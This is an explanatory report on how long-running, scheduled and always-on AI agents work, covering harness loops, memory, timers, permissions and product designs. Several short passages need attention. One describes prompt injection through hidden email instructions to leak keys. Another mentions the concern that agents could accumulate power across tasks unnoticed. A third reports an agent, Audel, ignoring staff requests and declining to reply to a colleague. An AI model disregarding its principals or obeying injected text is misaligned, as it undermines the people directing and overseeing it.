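# The shift toward long-running and always-on AI agents

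## How an AI agent works and what remains when its task ends

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling an outside service or messaging another agent. Software engineers adopted agents first, and software engineering still accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the study's sample of traffic from outside developers.

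Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) notes that most agents run only when a user sends a message. Developers now also let agents work in the background, start them on a schedule, or keep them in service for weeks. All of these agents use the same loop, but they differ in what remains when a task ends and whether it is given to the model again when the next task begins.

### From a model to an agent

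A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, coded as numbers) and produces more tokens, one after another. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine which tokens are likely to come next. On its own, the model cannot open a file or run a program.

The harness makes that possible. It is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the loop and decides what the model sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools with their descriptions and parameters, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's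 request.

The model's reply either contains a tool call or is a final message to the user. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, such as the "shell" tool with a command that prints the contents of a file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

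At every step, the model produces text, and the harness carries out any action the text requests. This makes the harness a natural place for controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can check each tool call against rules before executing it. If a rule forbids the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

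### One failing test, from start to finish

A small example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* shows the whole cycle. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. (A test, in this sense, is a short program that checks whether another piece of code behaves as it should.)

1. The model requests a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt: three failures.
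2. The model requests the contents of two files, auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. The harness adds both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts, followed by a second run of the tests. The harness does both, and this time all three tests pass.
4. The model replies with text only, a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. The loop ends.

The edit in step 3 depends on the earlier steps because they put the error messages and source code in the prompt, where the model reads them.

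The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. This usually suggests that the work is complete, but the harness applies no other test of completion unless a developer adds one. Developers can also end the loop early by capping the number of tool-using cycles. A cap of two would have stopped this agent after it read the code but before it changed anything. Anthropic sets no default cap on cycles or spending, so a vague request such as "improve this codebase" can keep an agent running for a long time.

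Everything from the programmer's request to the closing sentence is one *turn*, a stretch of agent work between two human inputs. Sources define the word differently. In Anthropic's guide, each cycle is a turn, so this example has four. Bolin counts the whole sequence as one turn, and Anthropic's usage researchers likewise measure a turn from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The wider sense is more useful for asking how long agents work without a person.

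Suppose the programmer also asks for an update to the documentation. This begins a second turn, and the harness sends the model the entire first turn followed by the new message. Both turns belong to one *session*, a continuous transcript of messages and tool calls.

A *run* is the work an agent does from the event that wakes it until it stops. Anthropic uses the term for agents that can start without a human message. In the login example, that event is the programmer's request, so the run and the turn coincide. If a timer had started the same repair at three in the morning, it would still have been a run, but nobody would have been there to start it or receive the result.

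The transcript cannot grow forever, because every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Bolin points out that this limit covers the model's input and output together. Fixing three tests comes nowhere near it, but a turn with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it, since every file the agent opens and every line of test output takes up room. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces all or the older part of the transcript with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive the summary. An agent can therefore lose track of an early instruction while it is still working on the task. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness inserts again with every request.

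### What remains

Working on the login code doesn't change the model's weights. That would take further training, which is a separate process. If the programmer opens a new session the next morning, it starts with an empty transcript. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers, who call this the core challenge of long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

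Plenty does remain outside the model, though, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes where Claude Code keeps it. For the repaired login code, the position the next morning looks like this:

| What the task involved | Where it is now | What a new session gets from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | On the developer's servers, unchanged | The same model, with no trace of the task |
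| Transcript | In a text file on the programmer's computer | Nothing, unless the programmer resumes the old session |
| The repaired auth.ts | In the project folder | The new code, once the agent opens the file |
| Notes, if anyone saved some | In text files | The notes, which the harness loads at the start |

Resuming the old session restores the conversation, and new messages are added to the end. In a new session, the agent has only the earlier information that the harness loads or that the agent happens to look up.

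The notes come in two kinds. A person can write a file of standing instructions, such as which command runs the tests or how the team formats its code. The model can also write its own notes, based on the user's corrections and preferences. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes, whichever comes first. Both kinds are added to the prompt as text. Anthropic says Claude treats them "as context, not enforced configuration", so they make a behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it. A developer who wants to rule something out has to block it in the harness.

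A later agent that opens the repaired file, auth.ts, starts from the earlier agent's work, even though nobody would call the file a memory. An agent that can write files can also leave a to-do list in an ordinary project folder, where a later session may find it even if nobody switched on a memory feature.

Even within a session, the interface through which developers reach Claude keeps nothing between requests by default, so the harness must send the full history every time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. The Chinese model Kimi works the same way. Its developer guide gives the example of a user who mentions being 27 years old. Unless the next request repeats that message, the model has no access to the user's age. In the test repair, the model could therefore connect step 3 to step 1 only because the harness resent the history. Developers can also insert into the history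 replies that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them.

Resending everything sounds wasteful, and in terms of data it is. If each cycle adds *k* tokens to the transcript, then over *n* cycles the harness sends

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. A hundred cycles of 1,000 tokens each produce a transcript of 100,000 tokens, but the harness has by then sent about five million. Bolin concedes that the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. What rescues the arrangement is caching. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse the computation for that part, and the cost of running the model then grows only in proportion to the length.

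Developers can leave some of this storage to the provider. OpenAI's interface has an optional setting that lets developers refer back to an earlier response. As of January 2026, Codex did not use it, partly to accommodate customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data. Anthropic is testing conversation threads that spare developers from resending old messages, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. In both cases, a server stores some text temporarily and the model's weights don't change.

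The software around the model provides continuity, both within a session and between sessions. Making a model more capable does not by itself add continuity, because someone still has to save the state and load it again. But a crude version takes little more than a text file and an instruction to read it, so engineering difficulty alone is unlikely to keep it rare for long.

### From chat to agents

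The chatbots of 2022 to 2024 used the same kind of model call but did much less with it. A person typed a question, the model returned text, and the person then did the work a harness does now, such as pasting the code into a file, running the test and copying the error message back into the chat window. The interface has changed little since then. Anthropic's *Request and response examples for the Messages API*, written for its Claude 3 models of 2024, already told developers to send the full history each time. But much more now happens between one human message and the next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions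 about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures exclude automated use with no person at the keyboard, which the researchers say is a substantial share of activity.

### The open question

None of this requires one task to affect the next. According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, developers usually build and evaluate agents as episodic systems, which take a task, finish it and reset. Longer tasks do not change that by themselves. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes long tasks from persistent operation, because an agent can spend days on a single objective and then terminate. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic reported a resurgence of always-on agents over the preceding months, with customers asking how to build them into their own products. Is continuity across tasks, where an agent's later tasks depend on state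 carried over from earlier ones, still an exception, and how soon might it become the norm?

Safety researchers ask what remains when a task ends because much of the reasoning about whether an agent is safe covers one task at a time. Ding and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails once a preference, credential or instruction saved during one task can authorize an action in a later one. Some researchers also worry that an agent that retains this information could accumulate power across many tasks, in steps too small for anyone reviewing a single task to notice.

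## Four meanings of "long-running"

People call an agent "long-running" for at least four reasons. The task may be long, meaning a skilled person would need many hours to do it. The agent may have a long run time, meaning the agent itself works for hours without human input. It may be in standing operation, where a timer or an outside event repeatedly triggers it without a new request from anyone. Or it may have cross-task continuity, where its work on one task depends on state carried over from earlier ones.

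An agent can have any one of these properties and lack the other three. The best-known measurements track task length, but the worry about agents accumulating power across many tasks is mostly about continuity. The measurements therefore support the worry only with a further premise connecting task length to continuity.

### Long tasks and long run times

Researchers usually state the length of a task in human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, estimates how long a task, in hours of human expert work, an AI agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. METR says this is not a measure of how long agents can act autonomously. An agent might do four hours of a programmer's work in ten minutes, or take all night on a task a person could finish in a few hours.

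A long time horizon also does not mean that people can safely leave an agent alone for that long. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that the time a human needs for a task is only a proxy for its difficulty. The test tasks are comparatively clean, and many real uses demand far more than 50% reliability.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) also treats a long horizon as a property of the task, but measures it by the number of successive decisions or actions the task requires rather than by human time. The various counts can differ widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, Vending-Bench, in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. The paper also distinguishes the length a task requires from the actual length of a run. If an agent keeps failing and trying again, a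 task of twenty operations can grow to eighty, so a long run is sometimes a sign of trouble. In the paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

Clock time is also ambiguous, because an agent can spend it waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney et al., 2026) has 100 tasks in which an agent watches a simulated website for an event it cannot speed up, such as a share price reaching $520. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with two waiting tools. One put the agent to sleep for a fixed time, after which it had to check the page again. The other let the agent name a condition and resume when the page met it. In tasks stretched to 40 minutes, the wait was equally long with both tools, but the agents with the fixed timer cost about ten times as much ($4.65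 against $0.48) and completed fewer tasks (56% against 69%). Run time is therefore a more informative measure of an agent if it counts only the time spent working.

### Standing operation and continuity

Standing operation concerns what starts the work. If a timer started the repair of the login code every night, the agent would be in standing operation even if each repair took two minutes and none affected the next.

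Continuity concerns what the work starts from, and it is easy to confuse continuity within a task with continuity between tasks. *Work Agents* (2026) relays a scheme with three levels. Within one context window, the agent's reasoning steps have to fit together; across context windows, it has to keep its place in the work; and across tasks, it accumulates experience. An agent that spends a week translating a large program into another programming language may go through dozens of context windows and will need good notes, but this is all one task. If the developers delete the notes at the end of the week, nothing carries over to the next task.

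*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia et al., 2026) makes the same distinction in different terms. A *long-horizon task* has one objective and ends when the agent has dealt with it. A *long-lived setting* consists of the users, files, rules, decisions and procedures whose effects outlast any single task. Two tasks belong to the same setting when one can change the conditions under which the agent interprets or carries out the other.

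### What makes an agent "always-on"

Ding and colleagues build their definition of an always-on agent entirely on continuity. An agent is always-on if its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, depends on state that it accumulated earlier and that goes beyond the current prompt or task. This can be put as a test. Let *x* be the current prompt and task, and *m* whatever the agent has saved from before. The policy depends on saved state if, for some *x* and *m*,

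*P*(action | *x*, *m*) ≠ *P*(action | *x*, nothing saved).

In words, wiping the saved state would sometimes change what the agent does. Ding and colleagues then give three conditions that an engineer can check against a real system:

1. The agent has an identity that persists across sessions or restarts, so that people can recover the same agent after an interruption and hold it accountable for what it did before.
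2. It maintains durable state that it owns and can change. This state may concern users, tasks, tools, environments, policies or other agents, and it outlives the interaction that created it.
3. It can use that state in later actions. Notes that an agent writes but never reads don't count.

Under this definition, an agent that wakes once a day, or only when a user opens a session, is always-on if it acts on what it saved earlier. An agent that runs continuously but resets all its state between requests is episodic, because it retains nothing that can authorize a later action. The definition also excludes a model that answers questions about a very long document and an agent that looks things up in a fixed library without adding to it.

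Where the saved state has real consequences, Ding and colleagues also ask for *temporal accountability*. The system should keep a dated record of its knowledge and the reasons for its actions, and people should be able to find and repair state that later proves contaminated. An agent that doesn't meet this requirement can still be always-on. One table in the survey describes always-on agents as governing their durable state "by definition", but that can't be the intended test. The survey's main criticism is that existing systems mostly fail to govern their state, and under that test those systems wouldn't count as always-on.

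The condition about identity depends on what has to stay the same. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the lasting part of an agent as a triple (*I*, *M*, *B*): a representation of its identity, its private memory and unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and server underneath are replaceable. An agent could therefore survive the replacement of its model, provided that people can trace its version history and someone has the authority to approve each change. On this view, inspecting the model's weights won't settle whether an agent has persisted.

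Anthropic's guide of November 2026 defines always-on agents more narrowly, as "stateful and proactive", meaning that they manage context across sessions and act without direct supervision. The guide also warns against taking the name literally, since no model is running most of the time. Ding and colleagues agree on that point but disagree about proactivity. Anthropic makes it half of the definition, whereas Ding and colleagues count a trigger as one more item of saved state and consider it a category error to treat it as the defining feature.

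Even "stateful" has more than one meaning. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report what they are doing, uses the word for agents with a stable identity, a process that keeps running between requests and knowledge of their current tasks. By this definition, a service that runs for months can be stateful even if it remembers none of its past conversations. Conversely, *Synergy* (2026), which describes an agent system of that name, argues that an agent that disappears between invocations can keep its data and still not be a continuing participant. The system therefore includes an agenda, a lasting list of future actions that the clock or outside events can trigger.

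Anthropic's usage is closer to what most people would picture. It is clearer to reserve "always-on agent" for agents that combine standing operation with saved state, and to call the property Ding and colleagues define "cross-task continuity."

### What can persist

Continuity also comes in parts. Zhu and Cai split persistence into six kinds, which the agent that repaired the login code can illustrate:

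| Kind of persistence | What lasts | In the login example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | The conversation, from turn to turn | The agent can still read the first error messages when the programmer asks for documentation |
| Task | Work that can pause and resume | It picks up a half-finished repair the next morning |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | It has a note that the same tests failed last week |
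| Skill | Procedures learned from earlier tasks | It has kept a script that resets the test accounts |
| Environment | The state of the world outside the agent | auth.ts stays repaired, and other people go on editing it |
| Authority | Credentials or permission to act | It can still write to the project folder after the repair |

Research systems have shown several of these separately. In Generative Agents, a simulated town, 25 characters stored memories, reflected on them and planned their days. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built a library of reusable, working code. Zhu and Cai note that neither achievement gives an agent legitimate authority to keep acting, and they regard lasting permissions as a qualitatively different risk from lasting memory. They advise researchers to report persistence "object by object" instead of inferring it from a phrase like "long-term agent".

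The advice is useful because the six kinds don't match the everyday idea of memory well. Interaction persistence and task persistence can both exist within a single task, so neither implies continuity across tasks. Authority can outlast a task even if the agent remembers nothing about it. Changes to the environment are hard to classify, because a later agent builds on the repaired file but the file belongs to the project. Ding and colleagues say people must be able to trace outside effects, such as payments and sent messages, back to the agent's records, but don't count these effects as part of its internal state.

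### One objective or a continuing system

*Artificial Id* focuses on control, meaning what determines whether an agent's behaviour continues, stops or changes. In *long-horizon execution*, the agent works on one objective that somebody gave it, and the work ends when that objective does, however long that takes. In *persistent operation*, the agent keeps state after the work ends, and that state influences its later activity. A two-week search for a proof is long-horizon execution, while a two-minute nightly check that adapts to what happened on earlier nights would be persistent operation.

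This is close to the distinction that Ding and colleagues draw, but their paper also proposes an internal "drive", which saved state does not supply. The drive would carry over between tasks and favour one pursuit over another, while a language model works out how to do each of them. Today's agents with memory typically still get their objectives from outside, and an agent may well save state without choosing what to pursue.

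The evidence for such a drive is thin. The paper's experiment simulated a bacterium run by a succession of very small controllers. Those that could sense had twenty parameters each. Food prolonged a controller's life, and when a controller expired, a mutated copy of a survivor took over the same body. The populations evolved to keep the body near food, although no one had given them that goal, and most readjusted after the experimenter reversed a sensor. But the experiment contained no language model and, as the paper acknowledges, did not test persistence across task boundaries. The distinction between long-horizon execution and persistent operation doesn't depend on this evidence.

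Dou and colleagues also require more than saved state. An agent that works for hours and has a long-term memory is still what they call an "agent in the small" if both serve only its current objective. A persistent agent, for them, also does *lifecycle tasks*, which are meant to maintain or improve the conditions that future tasks share. Preparing a report is an ordinary task, while correcting a saved preference so that all future reports come out right is a lifecycle task. The correction is a lifecycle task even if a user asks for it, and preparing a single report is an ordinary task even if the agent does it unprompted.

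### Five hard cases

The table applies the four properties and the two definitions of "always-on" to five systems that people might all describe as long-running.

| Case | Long task | Long run time | Standing operation | Cross-task continuity | Always-on for Ding and colleagues? | Always-on for Anthropic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly job that opens a fresh session | Usually not | Usually not | Yes | Little: permissions last, memory doesn't | Probably not | No, proactive only |
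| Chatbot that remembers preferences | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, stateful only |
| About 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem | Yes | Yes, with human intervention | No | Slight: people passed on results | No | No |
| Monitor that sleeps for weeks until one event | No | No, mostly waiting | Yes, until the event | No | Depends on where a task ends | Doubtful |
| Agent that never stops generating thoughts | Not necessarily | Short runs, weeks in service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

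*The nightly job.* According to Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, the user saves a prompt, selects the repositories (project folders under version control) and chooses which outside services the agent may use. Each run normally opens a new session with a fresh copy of the repositories, so the prompt has to contain everything the agent needs to know. By default, the agent puts its changes on a separate branch and the next run starts from the project's main version, so last night's edits don't reach tonight's run until somebody merges them.

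One run can still influence the next. One of Anthropic's suggested jobs labels newly reported problems in a team's issue tracker, where the next run can see the labels. The job also keeps its access to outside services, and whatever it does there appears under the user's name. Ding and colleagues include agents with stored triggers and agents with lasting grants of access among their always-on systems, and this job has both. But the user set the schedule and granted the access, so it is hard to call either one state that the agent owns. On the stated conditions, the job looks episodic. It is easier to describe in Zhu and Cai's terms, as a job with persistent authority but no persistent episodic memory. The case is different if the user sets up the job inside a project, because a run can then continue an existing thread instead of opening a new session.

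The definitions disagree most plainly about the chatbot. *The Horizon Gap* uses nearly the same example, a system that stores preferences across short and otherwise independent conversations, to show that long-term memory doesn't require a long task. Ding and colleagues include such systems because the saved facts shape later replies. Anthropic's definition excludes a chatbot that waits for the user to speak. Under Dou and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether maintaining those preferences is ever a job in its own right.

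OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that the equations of fluid motion can produce unbounded speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. A group of on the order of 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, so the task was certainly long, though nobody has measured how long it would take humans.

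Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working largely autonomously. But the 88 hours cover the whole effort, and no agent necessarily worked that long without human input. In that time, OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems, pooled the most useful ideas from different groups and switched to a newer version of the model. The figure also doesn't account for work done in parallel. If 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century.

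Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. If these count as two tasks, the later one drew on the earlier. But people chose and delivered the material, and the whole effort had a single final objective, so it was long-horizon execution in the terms of *Artificial Id*. The change of model matters less than it might seem, because an agent's memory and identity can in principle survive such a change.

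*The sleeping monitor.* The monitors in SentinelBench wait for minutes, but a developer could have one wait for weeks. How much it must remember depends on the wording of the request. Maldaner and colleagues contrast an alert when a post passes 100 likes with an alert when it gets 100 *more* likes. An agent with no memory can handle the first by checking the page each time it wakes, but for the second it must remember the starting number of likes.

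That starting count exposes an ambiguity in the survey. Ding and colleagues require state that lasts beyond the current *task*, but their example is state that lasts from one *invocation* to the next. A monitor that wakes 500 times for one request is invoked 500 times within a single task. If it remembers the number of likes, it is always-on under the invocation reading but an episodic agent with a long task under the task reading. The task reading fits better with the survey's central concern, which is that something saved for one purpose may authorize an action taken for another. A monitor that stops after a single alert also fits poorly with Anthropic's guide, which describes a cycle of waking and sleeping that repeats indefinitely.

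*The agent that never stops.* Laude's *Headlong* (2026) presents a harness in which an agent keeps generating thoughts even when nobody is talking to it. Each run ends and schedules the next, with growing pauses while no messages arrive, although Laude, which developed the harness with MIT, says the agent is never asleep. The agent is always-on by Ding and colleagues' definition because a record of its earlier thoughts feeds into later ones. If the harness wiped that record after every thought, the agent would be episodic, no matter how often it ran.

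Headlong also comes closest to the higher standard of Dou and colleagues. Laude's own agent, Audel, once found and repaired a fault in its memory system without anyone asking, which is clearly a lifecycle task. A process meant to retrieve relevant memories had run on every thought since Audel built it, but had never returned any. The fault illustrates why Ding and colleagues insist that an agent must be able to use its saved state.

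Headlong's tasks are hard to count because messages from every member of the team and projects that Audel started itself all enter a single stream, with no separate sessions. But state clearly carries over from one piece of work to another. Audel often passes on what people tell it, even though staff have asked it not to.

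## How scheduled and always-on agents are built and where they are used

Most always-on agents do far less thinking than Audel. In the design in Anthropic's November 2026 guide, the agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while it sleeps. An event, such as a new email or a nine o'clock alarm, wakes it. The agent then runs the usual loop of tool calls, saves information about what happened and sleeps until the next event.

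An ordinary program can watch for events, so the agent doesn't have to run all the time. In *Autonomous agents that sleep*, the programmer veelenga describes a setup for software projects in which only the controller, a program with no AI, runs all the time. It holds the saved state and receives events, such as a test result, a review comment or a new ticket. For each event, the controller starts one agent turn, which does the work, returns a line about the outcome and exits. The controller then records the outcome and waits for the next event.

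### Five components and the failures they prevent

Anthropic builds the cycle from an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Business software has long had versions of all five, but using a language model to decide what to do about each event is new.

The simplest way to wake an agent is to let every source of events call it directly. Anthropic points out that two events arriving together can then start competing runs, and that a crash can lose an event. An *event inbox* puts a durable list, usually a database table, between the sources and the agent. One small program writes each event to the list as it arrives, and another, the worker, reads the list and starts the runs. If the worker crashes, the event is still on the list when the worker restarts. The inbox also tracks each event's status and filters out duplicates, which are common because many web services resend a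 notification when they get no reply.

*Timers* let an agent act when no event triggers it. If a supplier doesn't answer an email, for example, the agent needs a timer to remind it to check. Cloudflare's *long running agents*, a guide for developers who run agents on the company's servers, warns that timers inside a running program disappear when the program hibernates, along with unfinished network requests and unsaved variables. The guide's example, a project manager agent that lasts for weeks or months, therefore has to keep its schedule in durable storage.

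A timer that goes off at regular intervals is often called a heartbeat. Campbell's *How I Added an Agentic Heartbeat to Claude Code Using Built-in Tools* reduces it to a timer, a file describing the current state, and a step in which the model decides whether to act. In the agent software documented in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat never interrupts a turn in progress, a waiting user message always goes first, and an agent that misses several heartbeats gets only one when it is free again. Without that last rule, an agent with a half-hourly heartbeat whose computer was off from Friday evening to Monday morning would run more than a hundred identical checks when the computer came back on.

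*Memory* prevents each run from starting blank. The basic technique, which Claude Code uses, is to save text and load it again, but an agent that adds a note after every run for months will accumulate notes that repeat or contradict each other. ZenML's *Asynchronous Agents and Long-Horizon Task Execution at Scale* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic talk, says the company's systems therefore consolidate memory both during the agent's own work ("in-band") and in a separate process ("out-of-band").

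Permissions matter more when an agent runs unattended, because no programmer is there to refuse a risky command. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do alone. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes how a member-run AI service handles this for its four agents. Each has its own account on the machine, a defined job, a defined chat room and a limit on what it can access. Only a person has full control of the machine.

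Passwords and access keys need separate treatment, because an agent that can read a key can also leak it. An email might contain hidden instructions to send the key to a stranger, and the model might follow them. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents gives the agent only a placeholder. The service adds the real key to a request as it leaves the agent's isolated environment, and only if the request is going to an approved web domain. This stops the agent from giving the key away, but the agent can still misuse the approved service, since a request to delete a customer's records would carry the same valid key as a request to read them.

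The *outbox* handles how the agent's work reaches other people. It is needed because a program can crash after doing something but before recording that it did it. Eisele (2026), in *Quarkus Transactional Outbox*, explains the general pattern with a web shop that saves an order but crashes before telling the warehouse, so the warehouse never receives the order. The shop can prevent this by saving the order and the message to the warehouse in one database transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. A separate program then sends the saved messages and marks them as sent.

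That leaves a smaller gap, because a program that crashes after sending a message but before marking it as sent will send it again. A warehouse computer can recognise the repeat by its ID number, but a customer will get the same email twice. Loop & Retry's *The timeout that might have worked* (2026) describes the same problem in agents. When a connection dies halfway through a request, the agent logs an error and tries again, although the original request may have gone through. The article advises treating a timeout as an unknown outcome instead of a failure, and looking for the action's effect before repeating it, which for an email means checking the Sent folder.

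### A week in a shared mailbox

Suppose a furniture shop gives an agent the job of watching its shared mailbox. The agent may read all the mail and write drafts, but a clerk has to approve anything that goes outside the shop. One late order might produce the following week. (The table omits the clerk's later approvals.)

| When | What wakes the agent | What the agent does | What is in storage afterwards |
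| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:05 | A customer asks where order 118 is | Drafts a reply to the customer and a query to the delivery company | The email's status (handled); two drafts awaiting approval; a note with the order number, the tracking number and the customer's name |
| Monday 09:40 | The clerk approves both drafts | Sets a timer, while the outbox program sends the drafts | Two messages with the status "sent"; a timer for Wednesday: "Has the delivery company answered?" |
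| Tuesday 14:00 | The clerk writes, "Copy in the warehouse whenever an order is late" | Confirms the instruction | A standing preference |
| Wednesday 09:40 | The timer | Finds no answer and drafts a reminder, with a copy to the warehouse | A draft awaiting approval; a new timer for Friday morning |
| Thursday 11:15 | The delivery company writes that the parcel will arrive on Monday | Drafts the good news for the customer | A draft awaiting approval; a note with the new date; no Friday timer, because the agent has cancelled it |
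| Friday 16:00 | A weekly timer | Sends the clerk a summary | A copy of the summary; the weekly timer, now set for next Friday |

Each run opens a new session, so on Thursday the agent has no transcript of Monday's conversation. The delivery company's email may give only a tracking number, and the agent needs Monday's note to connect that number to order 118 and to a customer who is waiting for a date.

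In this example, if a second customer writes at 09:05 on Monday, that email waits in the inbox instead of starting a competing run. If the shop's server restarts on Tuesday night, Wednesday's timer survives because it is stored in a database. If somebody sends an email telling the agent to forward last month's invoices, the agent can only write a draft, which won't be sent unless the clerk mistakenly approves it.

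Most of what the agent stores concerns order 118 and has no use once the parcel arrives. But the clerk's instruction on Tuesday will affect how the agent handles every late order from then on, so it is the one item in the table that clearly creates continuity across tasks. A mistake in saving it would also do the most lasting damage. If the agent saved it as "copy in the warehouse on all email", the warehouse would start receiving customers' complaints and payment details, and no single run would look obviously wrong.

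The example also shows how little an always-on agent may work, since its six two-minute runs total twelve minutes a week. An agent with a half-hourly heartbeat would wake 336 times a week. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens. At that price, reading 20,000 uncached tokens at each check would cost about $27 a week, and almost every check would find that nothing had happened. SentinelBench's agents with fixed timers wasted money in the same way.

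### When one run outgrows the context window

Each run in the mailbox example stays well below the limit of the context window. A run that lasts all night can exceed that limit many times over and call the model thousands of times. According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, keeping such a run going depends mostly on the harness.

Compaction keeps the transcript within the limit but can lose instructions. To reduce the damage, Claude Managed Agents stores the whole session in a log outside the context window. Anthropic's engineers explain that the model can retrieve any part of this log, such as the few events before a particular moment. They also mention the alternative of keeping the material in a programming environment, where the model writes code to search and filter it. With either method, the agent will look only if it has some sign that something is missing, so a complete log may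 not help if the summary drops an instruction without a trace.

Notes files avoid this problem for anything the agent identifies as important. An agent translating 200 files of code into another programming language can keep a list of the files it has finished, its naming decisions, and the tests that still fail. Compaction doesn't alter the list, which is not part of the transcript.

Checkpoints protect against a different danger, losing work when the program running the agent stops. The agent or its harness saves its position at intervals, so a crash after file 120 means redoing one file instead of 120. Cloudflare's rule is that any important work must be saved or recoverable. To follow it, developers mostly need to know which parts of a program are held only in the computer's working memory.

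The harness can also divide the work among subagents, each with its own context window. For example, the main agent might assign a subagent to find every place where the program handles dates. The subagent reads 100,000 tokens of code and returns a 500-token list, and only the list enters the main agent's transcript. However, the main agent can't see what the subagent overlooked.

### An agent that never sleeps

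Headlong, which Laude released in August 2026, does away with most of the sleep. At its core is an endless loop that asks a language model to choose its next thought given its past thoughts. Laude describes one pass through it roughly as follows:

1. A new entry in the agent's running log wakes the loop.
2. The harness assembles earlier entries into a prompt.
3. The model replies with some reasoning, a script of commands, or both. The harness runs the script immediately.
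4. This repeats until the model replies without a script or declares that it is done.
5. The run ends and schedules the next one. That wake-up becomes a new entry in the log, which takes the loop back to step 1.

So Headlong also has runs and, in a narrow sense, a timer, but its agents wake for a different reason. The mailbox agent wakes because a customer has written or because it decided to check on something. A Headlong agent wakes just because its last thought has ended, and it has no checklist unless it makes one.

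An email to the mailbox agent starts a run to deal with that email. But a message to Headlong is one more observation in the stream, and the agent decides whether to answer, so this design would not work for a shop's mailbox. When a colleague at Laude asked Audel to pass something along, Audel declined, and when the colleague followed up, Audel read the message and chose not to reply.

Laude's staff seem to enjoy it, though. Audel once reviewed two colleagues' unfinished work without being asked and found that one had written a particular AI model's name directly into the code. On its first day, it sent someone an audit of their eight abandoned lines of work, then corrected its count ten minutes later. The single stream of messages makes such connections easy, but Laude hasn't studied what happens when two people give the agent conflicting instructions.

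Headlong's core is less than 10,000 lines of Bash, a command language that current models use well, and the agent can inspect and change any part of it. Audel has been working on its own copy of the code. Laude calls Headlong alpha research software and tells users to cap spending on the agent's account because the agent runs around the clock. The evidence for the design so far is a few weeks of one team's experience with one agent.

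### What wakes the products and what they keep

Commercial products have mostly adopted agents that run briefly and then sleep for long periods, and they reached this design in stages. Background agents changed only where the work happens. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a programmer can hand a task to an agent on a remote machine and do something else in the meantime, but still has to start every task.

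Scheduled agents remove that step. OpenAI's Codex has Automations, which start on a schedule. Anthropic released two such products in 2026, according to the consultancy HatchWorks. Scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, its tool for office work, run hourly, daily or weekly. Claude Code Routines, for programmers, can also start when another program calls them or when something happens on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

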